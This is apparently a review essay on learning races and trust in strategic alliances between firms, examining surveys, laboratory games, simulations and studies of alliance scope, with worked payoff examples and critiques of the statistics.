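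Many alliances don't have a recorded end. Özman and Llerena, in *Strategic alliances and knowledge flows between firms*, began with 971 pairs of firms from technology alliances of 1984 to 1987. They kept only 223, because the others lacked an end date, figures on research spending or patents. They then compared the partners' cross-citations in the five years before the alliance with those in the five years after it ended.

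Özman and Llerena found that learning rose with the length of an alliance up to a point and then fell. If partners often learned quickly and left, we might expect a lot of learning in short alliances, so this finding counts somewhat against frequent quick races. It is not decisive, because they measured learning by adding together the citations in both directions. An alliance in which one firm learned a lot and the other learned nothing would therefore look the same as one in which each firm learned a little.

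In *The temporal effects of relative and firm-level absorptive capacity on interorganizational learning*, Schildt, Keil and Maula (2012) followed cross-citations over time and found a similar curve, with learning rising at first and declining later. The decline might come when a firm has learned what it wanted, or equally when the joint project is winding down and there is less to learn. Researchers could separate these explanations by checking whether alliances tend to end soon after one partner's learning slows while the other's continues.

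### Alliances that never form

Arora and colleagues conclude from this literature that few firms seem intent on racing. That is a reasonable reading of the alliances that exist, but a firm that expects its partner to race may refuse to join, and databases don't record alliances that never formed. Arora and colleagues cite a 2008 study by Katila, Rosenberger and Eisenhardt, which found that young firms were more likely to accept investment from established companies when they could defend against misuse of their knowledge.

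This kind of caution could make races look much rarer than the temptation to race. Suppose firms consider 100 alliances, and in 40 of them one partner would race. If the other partner recognizes the danger in 30 of these and refuses, 70 alliances form and 10 become races. A researcher who studied all 70 without error would find that 14 percent became races. A firm that could not tell which partners were dangerous would face a 40 percent chance of choosing one that would race.

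## Laboratory experiments and simulations of learning alliances

Researchers can't assign real firms to alliances at random, and they rarely know what each partner stood to gain by racing. In a laboratory experiment, they can set the payoffs and watch what people do. In a simulation, they also decide how the partners react to each other. This makes it easy to trace causes through many steps, but the results aren't based on observations of real behavior.

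### Prisoner's dilemma or assurance game

The payoffs in a prisoner's dilemma and an assurance game can look very similar. The table compares the earlier equal-partner assurance game with a prisoner's dilemma, also from Agarwal and colleagues. The figures show what one firm earns, and its partner faces the same payoffs.

| Who cooperates | Prisoner's dilemma | Assurance game |
|---|---|---|
| Both firms | 170 | 170 |
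| Only the partner | 190 | 120 |
| Only this firm | 110 | 100 |
| Neither firm | 120 | 110 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, a firm always earns more by holding back, so two sensible firms end up with 120 each. Holding back earns more in the assurance game only if the partner also holds back. The games differ mainly in what a firm earns when it holds back and its partner doesn't, which in a learning alliance is the reward for absorbing a partner's skills while sharing little in return.

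Gulati, Khanna and Nohria think that alliances are usually assurance games, though they accept that some are prisoner's dilemmas. In *Unilateral Commitments and the Importance of Process in Alliances* (1994), they argue that alliances fail so often partly because many partners view them as prisoner's dilemmas. Each partner fears that the other will exploit it, so both hold back and do worse than they could have.

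Whether an alliance is a prisoner's dilemma or an assurance game affects what a manager should do. Suppose the battery maker from the earlier examples commits itself first by building a factory for the joint car. In the prisoner's dilemma, the car maker then does best to hold back and earn 190, which leaves the battery maker with 110. In the assurance game, the car maker does best to cooperate, and both earn 170. Gulati and colleagues say that their fieldwork showed how vital such commitments can be, and that managers who think in terms of a prisoner's dilemma underestimate them.

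Repeated dealings are one reason to think they are right. Suppose the firms play the dilemma repeatedly, with a 50 percent chance of another round after each one, and each stops cooperating for good if the other cheats. If both cooperate throughout, each expects 340 in total. A firm that cheats at the start expects 190 in the first round and 120 from later ones, or 310 in total. Cooperating is therefore the best reply to a cooperative partner, as in an assurance game. With these payoffs, this holds whenever the chance of another round is above two in seven.

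A manager who says in an interview that a partner behaved well seldom knows how much the partner could have earned by cheating, and which game the two were playing depends on that amount. *Achieving Cooperation in Multiparty Alliances* (Zeng and Chen, 2003) describes alliances with several partners as a social dilemma in which a partner may earn more by defecting, but the alliance fails if everyone defects.

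### Five firms and a common pool

Agarwal and colleagues designed an assurance game in which five players each managed one firm in an alliance, and ran it with 405 business students. Of these, 300 were regular MBA students with an average of four years' work experience, 60 were executive MBA students with an average of 12 years, and 45 were undergraduates.

Each period, every firm received 20 units, and each unit it kept was worth $1,000 in experimental money. The researchers paid participants real cash according to how well they did. The alliance also had a common pool, which started at 100 units and which firms could add to or take from. If the pool reached 150, every firm received a bonus, which represented the common benefit. The pool then lost a third of its units, so a pool of 150 shrank back to 100 and the firms had to add another 50 to earn the next bonus. Participants knew that the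 game had a one in five chance of ending after each period. The researchers had drawn the length in advance, and all groups played 11 periods.

The researchers varied the bonuses and whether participants could communicate. High bonuses were $35,000 or $40,000 per firm, and low ones were $4,000 or $5,000. In mixed groups, three firms had high bonuses and two had bonuses of $5,000. Participants knew their own bonus and whether the other firms' bonuses were all high, all low or mixed. Some groups could send text messages to the whole alliance or privately to one member.

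With high bonuses, the simplest solution is for each firm to add 10 units. Each then earns at least $45,000 from its bonus and the 10 units it keeps. If one firm adds nothing, the pool stops at 140 and that firm earns only $20,000. But a firm that expects the others to add nothing does best to add nothing too, because it can't supply 50 units alone. With low bonuses, the five firms do better not to cooperate, because together they would give up $50,000 to earn $23,000 in bonuses.

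| Bonuses | Could they talk? | Groups | Periods in which the pool reached 150 | Average units added per period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | no | 17 | 0% | 0.5 |
| High | no | 15 | 27% | 13.6 |
| Mixed | no | 16 | 10% | 3.0 |
| High | yes | 16 | 59% | 35.4 |
| Mixed | yes | 17 | 22% | 20.5 |

Communication roughly doubled the success rate in both kinds of group, but mixed groups that could talk still did slightly worse than high-bonus groups that couldn't. Even the most successful groups failed in about four periods out of ten, although cooperation would have earned each firm more than twice as much as holding back.

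The messages suggest how talking helped. One participant explained that if everyone added 10 each time, the pool would always return to 100. Another admitted a mistake and wrote, "I am putting 15 now to win back your trust". The researchers read the messages only informally, so we can't tell how much of the benefit came from understanding the arithmetic and how much from trust. Experienced managers might need less help with the arithmetic.

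Groups that couldn't talk rarely recovered from a bad start, while those that could did better as the game went on. The rules made recovery hard. If nobody contributes in the first period, the pool falls to about 67, and the group must add 83 of its next 100 units to reach the target. After a second period without contributions, it can't reach the target in a single period. Partners in many real alliances can probably repair an early mistake more easily.

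The comparison is also less certain than one would expect from the number of participants. The researchers' basic tests treat every period as a separate observation, although what a group does in one period strongly affects the next. If each group had either always succeeded or always failed, the rates of 27 and 59 percent would mean that about 4 of 15 groups succeeded in one condition and 9 of 16 in the other. Chance would produce a difference that large about one time in seven. The groups weren't that consistent, so the evidence is stronger than this, but I would still want to see the result repeated.

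### What the experiment says about racing

Agarwal and colleagues conclude that good incentives are necessary but not sufficient for an alliance to succeed. Their experiment is good evidence that good incentives are not sufficient, but its design nearly guaranteed that they would be necessary, because with low bonuses the joint project cost more than it returned. They also ran no low-bonus groups that could talk.

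The low-bonus groups were not in a learning race either, because in a race the partners spoil a project that would have been worth completing. A bonus of $20,000 for every firm would have come closer to a race. By my calculation, each firm would then expect $150,000 over the whole game if all five kept adding 10 units. If one firm took the 100 units in the pool at the start and the others then stopped adding any, it would expect $200,000 and the others $90,000. If all five split the pool immediately, each would expect $120,000. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and without a treatment like it we don't learn how often people race when racing is profitable.

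The mixed groups came closest to a race, because the two firms with small bonuses could each expect only $25,000 in bonuses over the whole game but could take $100,000 at once by raiding the pool. The researchers recognize this temptation, which makes the low success rate in mixed groups hard to interpret. The groups may have failed because two members gained by raiding the pool, rather than because unequal partners find it harder to coordinate.

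High bonuses may not have removed this temptation completely. The researchers calculate that a firm that raids a full pool gains $150,000 and loses bonuses worth at least $175,000, but they assume the firm was adding nothing to the pool. A firm that had been adding 10 units each period also saves those units. With a $35,000 bonus, it comes out $15,000 ahead if it can also take the other firms' latest contributions, but loses $25,000 if it can take only the 100 units that were there at the start.

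### Students and firms

Students playing for small sums may not behave like managers. In response to this concern, Agarwal and colleagues report that the executive students' success rates did not differ significantly from those of the other students. They also cite earlier experiments in which experienced decision makers did no better than students, and sometimes did worse.

I am more concerned about the differences between the game and an alliance. Players couldn't choose their partners, sign contracts or credibly threaten anyone who cheated, all of which could help real firms cooperate. But the players knew the rules and could see exactly how many units the pool held, while a real firm often can't tell whether its partner is sharing its best knowledge.

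The units are also a poor model of know-how, because a firm that takes one from the pool deprives the others of it. A firm that learns its partner's skill leaves the partner with the skill, and harms the partner only later, by competing or demanding better terms. The experiment is therefore better evidence of whether people will contribute to a shared project than of whether they will steal what a partner knows.

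Agarwal and colleagues compare their results with the alliance between Ford and Mazda, using a 1992 *BusinessWeek* article. The companies had by then worked together for 13 years. They considered each joint project separately and approved it mainly if it benefited both. They wrote down principles for pricing deals and sharing costs, and four executives monitored the alliance. Mazda's president thought it most important that people meet face to face and talk freely. The case fits the experiment, but it is a known success, and an alliance that failed might have held just as many meetings.

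Working project by project also lets partners learn about each other before much is at stake. McCarter, Mahoney and Northcraft propose that partners make small joint investments that leave them free to invest more later. Each success builds some trust and makes each partner less uncertain about what the other will do. This seems most useful in an assurance game, because in a dilemma a partner might behave well while the stakes are small and cheat once they are large.

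### When partners can leave

Participants in Agarwal and colleagues' experiment had to stay until the end, but Arend and Seale (2005), in *Modeling alliance activity*, treat an alliance as a repeated prisoner's dilemma that a partner can leave at each stage. In their proposed solution, each partner's expected average payoff equals its opportunity cost (what it could have earned elsewhere), so on average the partners gain nothing from the alliance. This result depends on which solution one chooses, because repeated games often have several and some allow lasting cooperation.

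They also explain why better strategies than tit-for-tat probably exist in this game. A firm that plays tit-for-tat cooperates at first and then copies its partner's last move. Suppose the game has the dilemma payoffs above and leaving pays 140 a round. Against a partner that never cooperates, tit-for-tat earns 110 in the first round and 120 in every later one. A firm that leaves after the first betrayal earns 140 in every later round.

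An exit option also changes how much a firm loses by cheating. When the cheated partner stayed and stopped cooperating, the cheating firm earned 120 in later rounds, and cooperating was worthwhile if the chance of another round was above two in seven. If the partner leaves instead, that chance has to be above two in five when both firms can earn 140 elsewhere, and above two in three when both can earn 160. As partners learn from each other and their outside options improve, they therefore need a higher chance of another round to keep cooperating.

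Arend, Seale and Steven Phelan tested several predictions of this kind in two experiments, reported in *Modeling alliance activity* (2006). The option to leave an alliance had a lower payoff than mutual cooperation but a higher one than mutual defection. They found that adding this option had a major effect on how the alliances performed.

### Simulating the loss of trust

Florian Kapmeier simulates alliances week by week using system dynamics, a method that represents a system as quantities that build up or run down and the feedback loops between them. In his model of common and private goals, two firms send scientists to work on joint patents. Progress makes the scientists more committed, which leads to further progress. But each discovery leaves less to discover, and both firms withdraw people as they approach their goal. Each firm also tends to match the number of scientists its partner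 sends, and its managers send fewer if they lose trust in the partner.

In the model, a firm learns privately when some of the joint knowledge spills over into its other business. Once the firm has met its private goal there, its scientists become reserved. This sets off the loss of openness and trust described earlier, which slows the joint learning. Kapmeier ran the model with and without a private goal for one of the firms. In each run, the firms had agreed on 30 joint patents, or 15 each.

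| Firm 1's private goal | Joint patents | Managers' trust at the end |
|---|---|---|
| None | goal reached around week 30 | complete |
| 10 patents | goal reached | the partner's almost gone |
| 2 patents | about 55% of the goal | low |

A smaller private goal does more damage to the joint work. A firm that wants only two private patents gets them soon after the alliance starts, so its scientists stop sharing while most of the joint work remains. Its partner begins to withdraw people around week 17. A firm that wants ten private patents keeps sharing for longer, so the joint work is finished by the time trust has broken down, and the main damage is to the firm's reputation with future partners.

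Kapmeier's results follow from assumptions that the simulation can't test. Kapmeier assumes that scientists become less open once their firm has met its private goal, even if this costs the firm some of its joint patents. A firm that still wanted those patents would have a good reason to keep sharing, and the result might then disappear. Trust stays complete in the run without private goals because nothing else in the model can reduce it. In the run with the small private goal, the chart's scale for openness extends from 1 down to −4. This suggests that openness can become negative, but it is hard to say what negative openness would mean. Kapmeier calls the findings preliminary.

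The model is still useful because it makes a prediction that isn't obvious. If Kapmeier is right, a firm that wants one small thing can do more harm than a firm with larger private ambitions, at least when the small thing requires only a little of the joint work. Researchers could test this by asking firms at the start of an alliance what they want to learn, then recording when their scientists stop answering questions.

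### Disappointed expectations

In an earlier model, Kapmeier left out private benefits. When both firms expected three joint patents, they finished around week 20 and were satisfied, though trust fell slightly at first because there were no results. When one firm expected twice as many patents as the other, the less ambitious firm left around week 17 with what it wanted, and its partner ended with roughly 60 percent of what it had expected. When both firms raised their expectations from three patents to five, they stayed together until about week 60 and reached their goal.

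A partner can therefore leave early and disappoint the other without racing to learn. This result follows directly from the model's assumption that each firm withdraws its people as soon as it sees it has met its own goal. The more ambitious firm cannot pay its partner to stay.

Rajesh Kumar and Kofi Nti proposed a broader theory of disappointment in 1998, arguing that alliances change when partners notice a gap between what they expected and what they got. The gap may concern outcomes, such as how much a firm has learned or earned, or the process, meaning how the partners treat each other.

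Their distinction between disappointment about the outcome and about the process helps explain Kapmeier's results. In the run with the large private goal, the partner got all its patents but felt betrayed, so it was disappointed about the process. In the run with the small private goal, it was disappointed about both. In the earlier model, the more ambitious firm was disappointed only about the outcome, and might gladly have worked with the same partner again if they had agreed on a larger goal.

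Kapmeier's models don't test Kumar and Nti's theory, because he chose how his simulated firms would react. Surveys during real alliances could test it if researchers asked partners separate questions about results and about each other's behavior. If anger about the process matters as much as Kapmeier assumes, some firms should withdraw people even while the joint work is going well.

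## Trust between partners' staff as a protection

In Kapmeier's simulations, scientists at partner firms share what they know as long as they trust each other. Kale and colleagues go further and argue that trust also helps a firm protect its own core know-how while it learns from its partner. They attribute this to a high level of relational capital, which is the mutual trust, respect and friendship between the individuals who work together across partner firms.

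These aims seem to conflict, because friends at the battery maker who explain how to cool a cell could also let slip something confidential.

### How closeness could both teach and protect

Closeness helps a firm learn. The car maker's engineers must first find out who at the battery maker knows how to stop a cell from overheating. They then have to ask her, try what she suggests, get it wrong and ask again. People do this more readily with someone they know, and she will answer more fully if she doesn't suspect a trick.

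Closeness between partners' staff can protect a firm only if its partner's people pass up chances to copy its know-how. Kale and colleagues say that partners often specify what each considers proprietary and agree on codes of conduct, some of them informal. The battery maker might explain its cooling methods but keep its electrolyte recipe off limits. No contract can cover every conversation, so such a limit works mainly because people respect it. An engineer from the other firm who sees the recipe on a colleague's desk may leave it alone because she would be ashamed to copy it, or because her colleague would get into trouble.

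The way partners handle disputes may also protect them. In integrative conflict management, the partners work on a dispute together and look for a solution that suits both, instead of one side imposing its will. This takes regular contact and frank discussion, and some partners set up a formal joint body to watch for trouble. While they talk, they can settle what each should contribute and what is off limits. They may also notice early that somebody keeps asking questions the project doesn't require. (Talking helped people cooperate in Agarwal and colleagues' experiment too, though the players there had no secrets to protect.)

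Kale and colleagues concede that so much contact between staff makes it harder to control what leaves the firm. Friendship doesn't keep know-how from people who could use it, as a firewall would. An engineer who has spent two years beside the battery maker's staff can't forget what she saw when she designs her own firm's next battery. Even if she feels no temptation to cheat, she may use it because she no longer remembers where she learned it.

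Contact between partners' staff also weakens a protection that firms otherwise have without any effort. Olander et al. cite a 2002 article by Norman for the point that tacitness and complexity effectively protect core knowledge. But people learn tacit skills mostly by working side by side, which is also how they build relational capital.

### Knowing a partner and fearing its reaction

In *Does Familiarity Breed Trust*, Gulati (1995) distinguished two reasons why a firm might trust its partner. Knowledge-based trust comes from dealing with the partner and learning that it behaves fairly, while deterrence-based trust comes from the belief that the partner would lose too much by cheating. A firm may therefore have deterrence-based trust in a partner it considers thoroughly unscrupulous.

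Suppose the car maker would gain 10 by copying the electrolyte. The battery maker has a 30 percent chance of noticing, and would then cancel future business worth 40 to the car maker. Copying has an expected cost of 12, so the car maker holds back. If the two staffs become close and the chance of noticing rises to 50 percent, the expected cost rises to 20. Closeness can therefore strengthen deterrence even if it makes no one more honest.

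Near the end of the alliance, though, the remaining business might be worth only 15. Even with a 50 percent chance that copying is noticed, the car maker would then expect to lose 7.5 by copying, which is less than it would gain. Deterrence fails at this point, so the battery maker has to rely on its partner's sense of obligation. This is also when a firm that has finished learning decides whether to leave.

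A firm's good reputation can deter it from cheating a partner. *How Managers Can Build Trust in Strategic Alliances* (Meier, Lütkewitte and colleagues, 2016) describes reputation as a form of hostage, because a firm that cheats one partner puts its business with others at risk. The deterrent works only if those other partners hear about the cheating.

Relying on obligation is also difficult because engineers feel it, while executives make many of the decisions. An executive who has never met anyone from the battery maker can tell the car maker's engineers to start a competing project. Lavie, Lunnan and Truong studied what happens to alliances when one partner makes an acquisition. Lunnan explains that, if the relationship was close, a firm may see its partner's purchase of one of its competitors as a betrayal and fear that sensitive information will reach that competitor. Even if the partner's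 engineers remain trustworthy, some of their new colleagues work for the firm's rival.

People also change jobs. A new project leader won't have her predecessor's friendships with the partner's staff, and she may not know about a limit that the two sides agreed on in conversation but never wrote down.

### A survey of American companies

Kale and colleagues tested their claim by writing to 592 American companies with annual sales above $50 million, in industries where alliances are common, such as pharmaceuticals, computers and telecommunications. They asked an executive at each company to choose one of its alliances and pass the questionnaire to a manager directly involved in it. They received 278 replies, and 212 of these were complete, which is 36 percent of the companies contacted. The companies that replied had about the same sales and number of employees as those that didn't.

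The managers rated, from 1 to 7, how much they agreed with a series of statements. Five statements measured relational capital in terms of close personal interaction, mutual respect, mutual trust, personal friendship and reciprocity. Six measured conflict management, including whether the partners had an explicit way to resolve conflicts, solved problems jointly, involved top managers, and monitored contacts between their managers for signs of conflict. Three covered what the company had learned from its partner. Only two covered whether the company had protected its core skills and its "crown jewels".

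The researchers first analysed the answers with a separate regression for each outcome, controlling for how well the partners fitted together, earlier alliances between them, the alliance's age, the partners' nationality and whether they shared ownership. They then used a structural equation model, which estimates all the links at once and allows conflict management to work partly by building relational capital. They kept only partner fit as a control in this model.

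| Link | Regression with controls | Structural model |
|---|---|---|
| Relational capital and learning | 0.498 | 0.607 |
| Relational capital and protection | 0.328 | 0.130 (not significant) |
| Conflict management and learning | 0.335 | 0.290 |
| Conflict management and protection | 0.184 (significant only at the 10 percent level) | 0.332 |

The regression results are consistent with the claim. Managers who rated relational capital one point higher tended to rate learning roughly half a point higher and protection roughly a third of a point higher. In the structural model, relational capital still has a strong link with learning, but its link with protection is weak enough to be due to chance, and only conflict management has a clear link with protection.

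Kale and colleagues suggest that the two analyses differ because conflict management also builds relational capital, a link with a coefficient of 0.519 in the structural model. The indirect path from conflict management to protection, through relational capital, is therefore 0.519 × 0.130, or about 0.07, compared with a direct link of 0.332. For learning, the indirect path is about 0.32, slightly more than the direct link of 0.290. Relational capital may therefore explain much of how good conflict management helps partners learn, but very little of how it helps them keep secrets.

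The simple correlations in the article agree with the structural model. Protection has a correlation of 0.56 with conflict management and 0.45 with relational capital, and the correlation between those two is 0.67. A regression based on these correlations would give conflict management a coefficient of about 0.47 and relational capital about 0.14. The published regression without controls instead gives relational capital the larger coefficient, 0.401, compared with 0.186 for conflict management. The samples differ somewhat because some managers skipped questions, but this seems unlikely to explain such a large difference, so one of the tables may contain a mistake.

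The structural model isn't safe to rely on either. The article gives a p-value of 0.02 for the test of whether the model misfits the data, but the reported chi-square of 316 with 177 degrees of freedom implies a p-value far below 0.001. The model's other measures of fit are close to the usual thresholds. On balance, the survey gives fairly good support for a link between relational capital and learning, but only weak support for a separate link between relational capital and protection.

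If conflict management is what protects firms, the protection may come more from supervision than from friendship. The scale includes a joint body that watches for trouble and reports to top managers, which would probably work even if its members disliked each other.

### Shared ownership and earlier alliances

In the survey, shared ownership had no clear link with learning or protection. Its coefficient was 0.124 for learning and −0.120 for protection, and neither was significant. Shared ownership should protect partners, because each has money at stake in the venture and both can oversee it. The results could hide a protective effect if firms chose shared ownership for the alliances that looked most dangerous from the start.

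Earlier alliances between the same partners also had no clear link with learning or protection (0.077 and −0.067). This is more surprising, since researchers had often treated earlier alliances as a sign of trust. But the survey asked only whether there had been any, not how many there had been or how well they had gone.

Trust may also grow unevenly. Gulati and Sytch (2008), in *Does familiarity breed trust?*, studied the suppliers of two American car makers and found that shared history has a complex effect on trust, with a period of ambivalence early in the relationship. Partners that have worked together once may therefore trust each other no more than strangers do.

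Meier and colleagues reached a similar conclusion after combining 64 studies, which covered 8,964 alliance relationships. They found that earlier ties affected trust less than they had expected. Trust depended more on how the partners dealt with each other, including how they communicated and whether they expected to keep working together, than on similar cultures or formal arrangements. They also found a strong link between trust and alliance performance. But an alliance can perform well while one partner's secrets leak to the other, so this link isn't evidence that trust protects those secrets.

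### What one manager can know

Kale and colleagues surveyed only one partner in each alliance, a limitation they acknowledge. This matters a great deal for claims about learning races, because a firm would report high learning and high protection if both partners respected each other's limits, but also if it had won a race by learning a lot from its partner while giving away nothing important. The loser of that race might have reported low protection and a less friendly relationship.

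Low-key alliances could also score well on protection because the partner never wanted the company's most valuable assets. A manager can then truthfully say that the company has kept them. The survey does not measure how hard the partner tried to get them.

As in Dhosi's survey, the same manager rated both the relationship and its results, so his general opinion of the alliance may have influenced both ratings. If managers' ratings of relational capital and protection each had a correlation of 0.67 with their general satisfaction, and nothing else connected the two ratings, they would have a correlation of 0.67 × 0.67, or 0.45, with each other, which is the figure in the survey. The survey's correlation could therefore have arisen without any protective effect, though it may not have.

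A more serious problem is that managers may not know what has leaked, and trusting managers may be the least likely to notice. Suppose 30 of 100 alliances with close staff leak, as do 20 of 100 with distant staff. If the trusting managers notice only 10 of their leaks and the wary ones notice 15 of theirs, managers surveyed will report that 90 percent of the close alliances and 85 percent of the distant ones kept their secrets, when the true figures are 70 and 80 percent. Readers of the survey would conclude that closeness protects secrets when it was making leaks more likely.

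Leaks between alliance partners seem common enough to matter. MIT Sloan Management Review's *The Hidden Battle for IP Protection in Alliances* reports research that found traceable knowledge spillover in at least half of alliances, though only 10 percent of these cases led to a legal dispute. Not all of these leaks involve theft or a broken contract. The article adds that companies hesitate to admit that a partner has preyed on them, because the admission could damage their reputation with shareholders and future partners. A manager might therefore know of a leak and still not report it in a survey.

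Some leaks become obvious only when it is too late. According to MIT Sloan Management Review, American Superconductor supplied essential software for wind turbines made by its partner Sinovel. Sinovel reverse engineered the software and introduced new turbines without it. American Superconductor's share price fell by 84 percent, and it cut 700 jobs. If a researcher had asked its managers about the alliance a year or two earlier, they might well have said that their core technology was safe.

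### Whether trust comes before or after good behavior

Trust could also be the result of protection. If engineers from a car maker and a battery maker work together for three years and nothing they say turns up in a rival product, they come to like and trust each other. If the car maker had copied the battery maker's electrolyte in the first year, the battery maker's staff would have stopped having lunch with its engineers. Friendship and protection would therefore go together even if friendship never prevented a leak.

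The alliances in the survey were 3.7 years old on average, which is ample time for good results to have produced trust between the partners' staff. Kale and colleagues say that success in learning or protection might influence relational capital, but leave the question to future research. They tested a model in which relational capital improves conflict management instead of the reverse, and it fitted worse. That test concerns a different link, so it can't rule out that good results produced the trust.

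Trust may prevent leaks, or it may only reflect a history without them. The difference matters to a manager deciding whether to post engineers to the partner's site and give them time to make friends, because the money spent on this improves security only if trust prevents leaks. Both explanations may be partly true, since partners that have behaved well come to trust each other and then have more to lose by behaving badly.

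A survey that measured relational capital in an alliance's first year and counted leaks afterwards could help show whether relational capital prevents leaks or results from their absence. It would still have to account for firms choosing partners they already knew to be honest.

### When partners become too close

In 1998 Jeffrey Dyer and Harbir Singh proposed the relational view, which holds that a firm's advantage over its competitors can come from its relationships as well as from what it owns. Trust matters in their account because it gives partners an incentive to share valuable knowledge, and because rivals find it hard to copy. A competitor can imitate a firm's contracts more easily than it can reproduce ten years of dealings between two groups of engineers. Kale and colleagues present their survey as consistent with this view, but Singh co-wrote both papers, so they are not quite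 independent.

Twenty years later, in *The Relational View Revisited*, Dyer, Singh and Hesterly (2018) were more cautious. They argue that informal trust, repeated ties and investments tailored to a partner often help an alliance create value but may later reduce its performance. The benefit of combining different resources can fade, and partners may then compete harder over what the alliance still earns. In the terms of the earlier models, the joint project becomes worth less while the partners' outside options stay high. Partners who have long been close may be slow to recognize this change.

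Villena, Revilla and Choi (2011), in *The dark side of buyer–supplier relationships*, found evidence that buyers and suppliers can become too close. They combined survey answers from 132 Spanish firms with objective data, and measured trust, friendship, shared goals and social ties between buyers and suppliers. As these grew, the buyer's performance improved up to a point and then declined. They explain that extreme closeness can make a buyer less objective and its supplier more opportunistic. For example, a buyer who has known a supplier's staff for years may stop asking other suppliers for prices, and a supplier who realizes this has less reason to offer a good price.

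The decline set in later when the firms worked together on strategic aims, such as new products and markets, than when they sought operational gains. This is mildly encouraging for research alliances, where the partners keep facing new problems. However, the study measured buyers' performance rather than what they leaked, and a supplier is usually a less dangerous partner than a direct competitor.

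*Partner trustworthiness, knowledge flow in strategic alliances, and firm competitiveness* (2016), a survey of 205 firms, bears more directly on leaks between rivals. Firms learned more from partners they considered trustworthy, whether or not the partners were competitors. Firms allied with non-competitors also reported less leakage when they considered the partner more trustworthy. In alliances between competitors, reported leakage fell at first as trustworthiness rose, then increased.

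Deliberate and accidental leaks could together produce this pattern. For example, a distrusted rival might deliberately take eight of a firm's methods and pick up one by accident. A moderately trusted rival might take three and pick up two, and a very trusted one might take two and pick up six. The total would fall from 9 to 5 and then rise to 8. A partner in another line of business would have less use for what its people happened to see, so it might never pick up that much. Alternatively, a rival might take more on purpose once it realizes that nobody is watching.

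The increase in reported leakage at high levels of trust is harder to dismiss than a finding that trust protects. Managers who trust their partners, or are pleased with them, may report fewer leaks than there were. Leaks may also destroy trust, leaving firms that have suffered many with low trust. These biases would all make the most trusted competitors look safer than they are, yet firms still reported more leakage to them than to moderately trusted ones. This is only one survey, and we would want to see it repeated on alliances between close rivals in particular.

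### More recent tests

Later research has mostly examined how firms can combine closeness with other protections. *Mitigating Mechanisms for the Dark Side of Collaborative Buyer–Supplier Relationships* (Villena, Choi and Revilla, 2021) examines possible remedies for excessive closeness, drawing partly on interviews with practitioners. It lists relational inertia and redundant knowledge among the problems of too much collaboration. Redundant knowledge is a problem because partners that have taught each other everything have little left to offer.

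*Knowledge sharing and knowledge protection in strategic alliances* (2020) examined trust and formal contracts as ways to manage sharing and protection together. In its survey of 302 Chinese firms, those that shared and protected knowledge at the same time developed new products more successfully. This supports Kale and colleagues' broader point that a firm needn't choose between learning and protecting. However, the survey measured the benefit as success in developing new products, which a firm can achieve even while some of its know-how leaks.

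*Does the Predator Become the Prey?* (Friedmann, Lavie and Rademaker, 2024) analysed 529 alliances of East Asian firms from 1999 to 2015. As in Friedmann's earlier work, firms that got around their partners' defenses learned to protect themselves, but each further gain in skill taught them less. The effect was also weaker when the earlier alliance had covered more stages of the business, from research to sales. A firm's ability to protect itself therefore depends partly on what it did in earlier alliances, which a survey about the current relationship would miss.

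Nobody seems to have followed both partners' staff from the start of an alliance and compared their trust with what knowledge later leaked. Researchers could use patent citations to measure some of that leakage without asking managers, but citations would miss tacit know-how.

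## Limiting what an alliance reveals

Partners that don't want to rely on trust can use the agreement to limit what each side sees. They can leave some activities out of the alliance, control who answers the other side's questions, wait until their secrets are safer, or make leaving expensive. All these measures also make it harder for the partners to learn together.

Limits on what an alliance reveals work better for some kinds of knowledge than for others. *The Scope and Governance of International R&D Alliances* (Oxley and Sampson, 2004) lists five kinds that a firm can pick up from its partner in joint research. The examples in the table are illustrative.

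| What the car maker could pick up | Example | How the battery maker could limit it |
|---|---|---|
| Hints about strategy and which ideas work | The battery maker has given up on one type of cell | Hardly at all |
| Figures to compare itself with | How many cells fail the battery maker's tests | Hardly at all |
| The identity of key people | Which engineer to hire away | Hardly at all |
| Written knowledge | The electrolyte recipe | By contract |
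| Tacit skill | How technicians keep the coating line running | By dividing the work so that staff rarely work side by side |

A hint can be very valuable. If the battery maker spent two years finding out that a type of cell doesn't work, a rival that learns this can skip those two years without copying anything.

### Choosing which activities to share

*The Scope of Alliances* ranks deciding what an alliance covers among the most important tasks for the people who set it up. Khanna argues that scope affects an alliance's stability through the mix of private and common benefits. A narrow alliance exposes less of a firm's know-how, but it leaves the partner with more business outside the alliance where it can use what it learns.

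A simple example, which is not Khanna's own model, shows the tension. Suppose the battery maker's know-how would be worth 100 to the car maker if the car maker learned all of it and used it throughout its business. Suppose also that the car maker learns a quarter of the know-how through an alliance that covers a quarter of its business. What it learns is worth 25, of which 6.25 comes from using it within the alliance and 18.75 from using it elsewhere.

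| Share of the car maker's business | Private benefit | Common benefit | Private minus common |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4.75 | 0.25 | 4.5 |
| 25% | 18.75 | 6.25 | 12.5 |
| 50% | 25 | 25 | 0 |
| 75% | 18.75 | 56.25 | −37.5 |

Private benefits exceed common ones by the most when the alliance covers a quarter of the business. Nervous partners who cut the alliance from half of the business to a quarter therefore make a race more tempting. Cutting it to 5 percent leaves little to gain from racing, but the alliance is then hardly worth having.

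An alliance with a narrow scope can still reveal a lot of know-how. NUMMI was a single factory, yet GM's managers there could watch most of Toyota's production system at work. If a small project reveals a skill that is useful everywhere, making the project smaller protects very little. Leaving out the kinds of activity that reveal the most may work better.

Oxley and Sampson tested whether direct competitors do this. They studied 208 research and development alliances that began in 1996 and involved makers of electronics or telecommunications equipment. They called an alliance narrow if the partners did only research and development together, and broad if they also shared manufacturing or marketing. Broad alliances can get a product to market sooner, because engineers, factory staff and sales staff work on it at the same time. Yet 63 percent of the alliances were narrow.

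Alliances were less likely to be broad if the partners came from the same country or industry. For an otherwise average alliance that aimed to improve an existing technology, the published coefficients imply a 53 percent chance of broad scope if the partners shared neither, 32 percent if they shared only a country, and 16 percent if they shared both. Alliances without a leading technology company were more often broad, perhaps because firms that are behind have less to lose.

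The result for industry is weaker than these percentages suggest. It was significant only at the 10 percent level, and it was not significant once the researchers controlled for legal systems and trade barriers, a step that also shrank the sample. Only about 28 of the alliances joined firms from the same industry, and about 20 of those (71 percent) were narrow, compared with 62 percent of the rest. The result for country is statistically stronger, but it may have little to do with leaks. A firm often needs a local partner to sell its products abroad, so partners from different countries would do more joint marketing anyway.

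Competitors seem to have avoided joint marketing in particular. Of the 37 alliances that added marketing but not manufacturing, none joined firms from the same industry, though we would expect about five to have done so. Of the 21 that added both, three joined such firms. Oxley and Sampson doubt that fear of competition law explains this pattern, because a 1984 American law had eased the treatment of research consortia and a 1993 extension covered joint production. But as they describe the changes, neither covered joint marketing, so competition law could still explain why none of the 37 alliances joined firms from the same industry.

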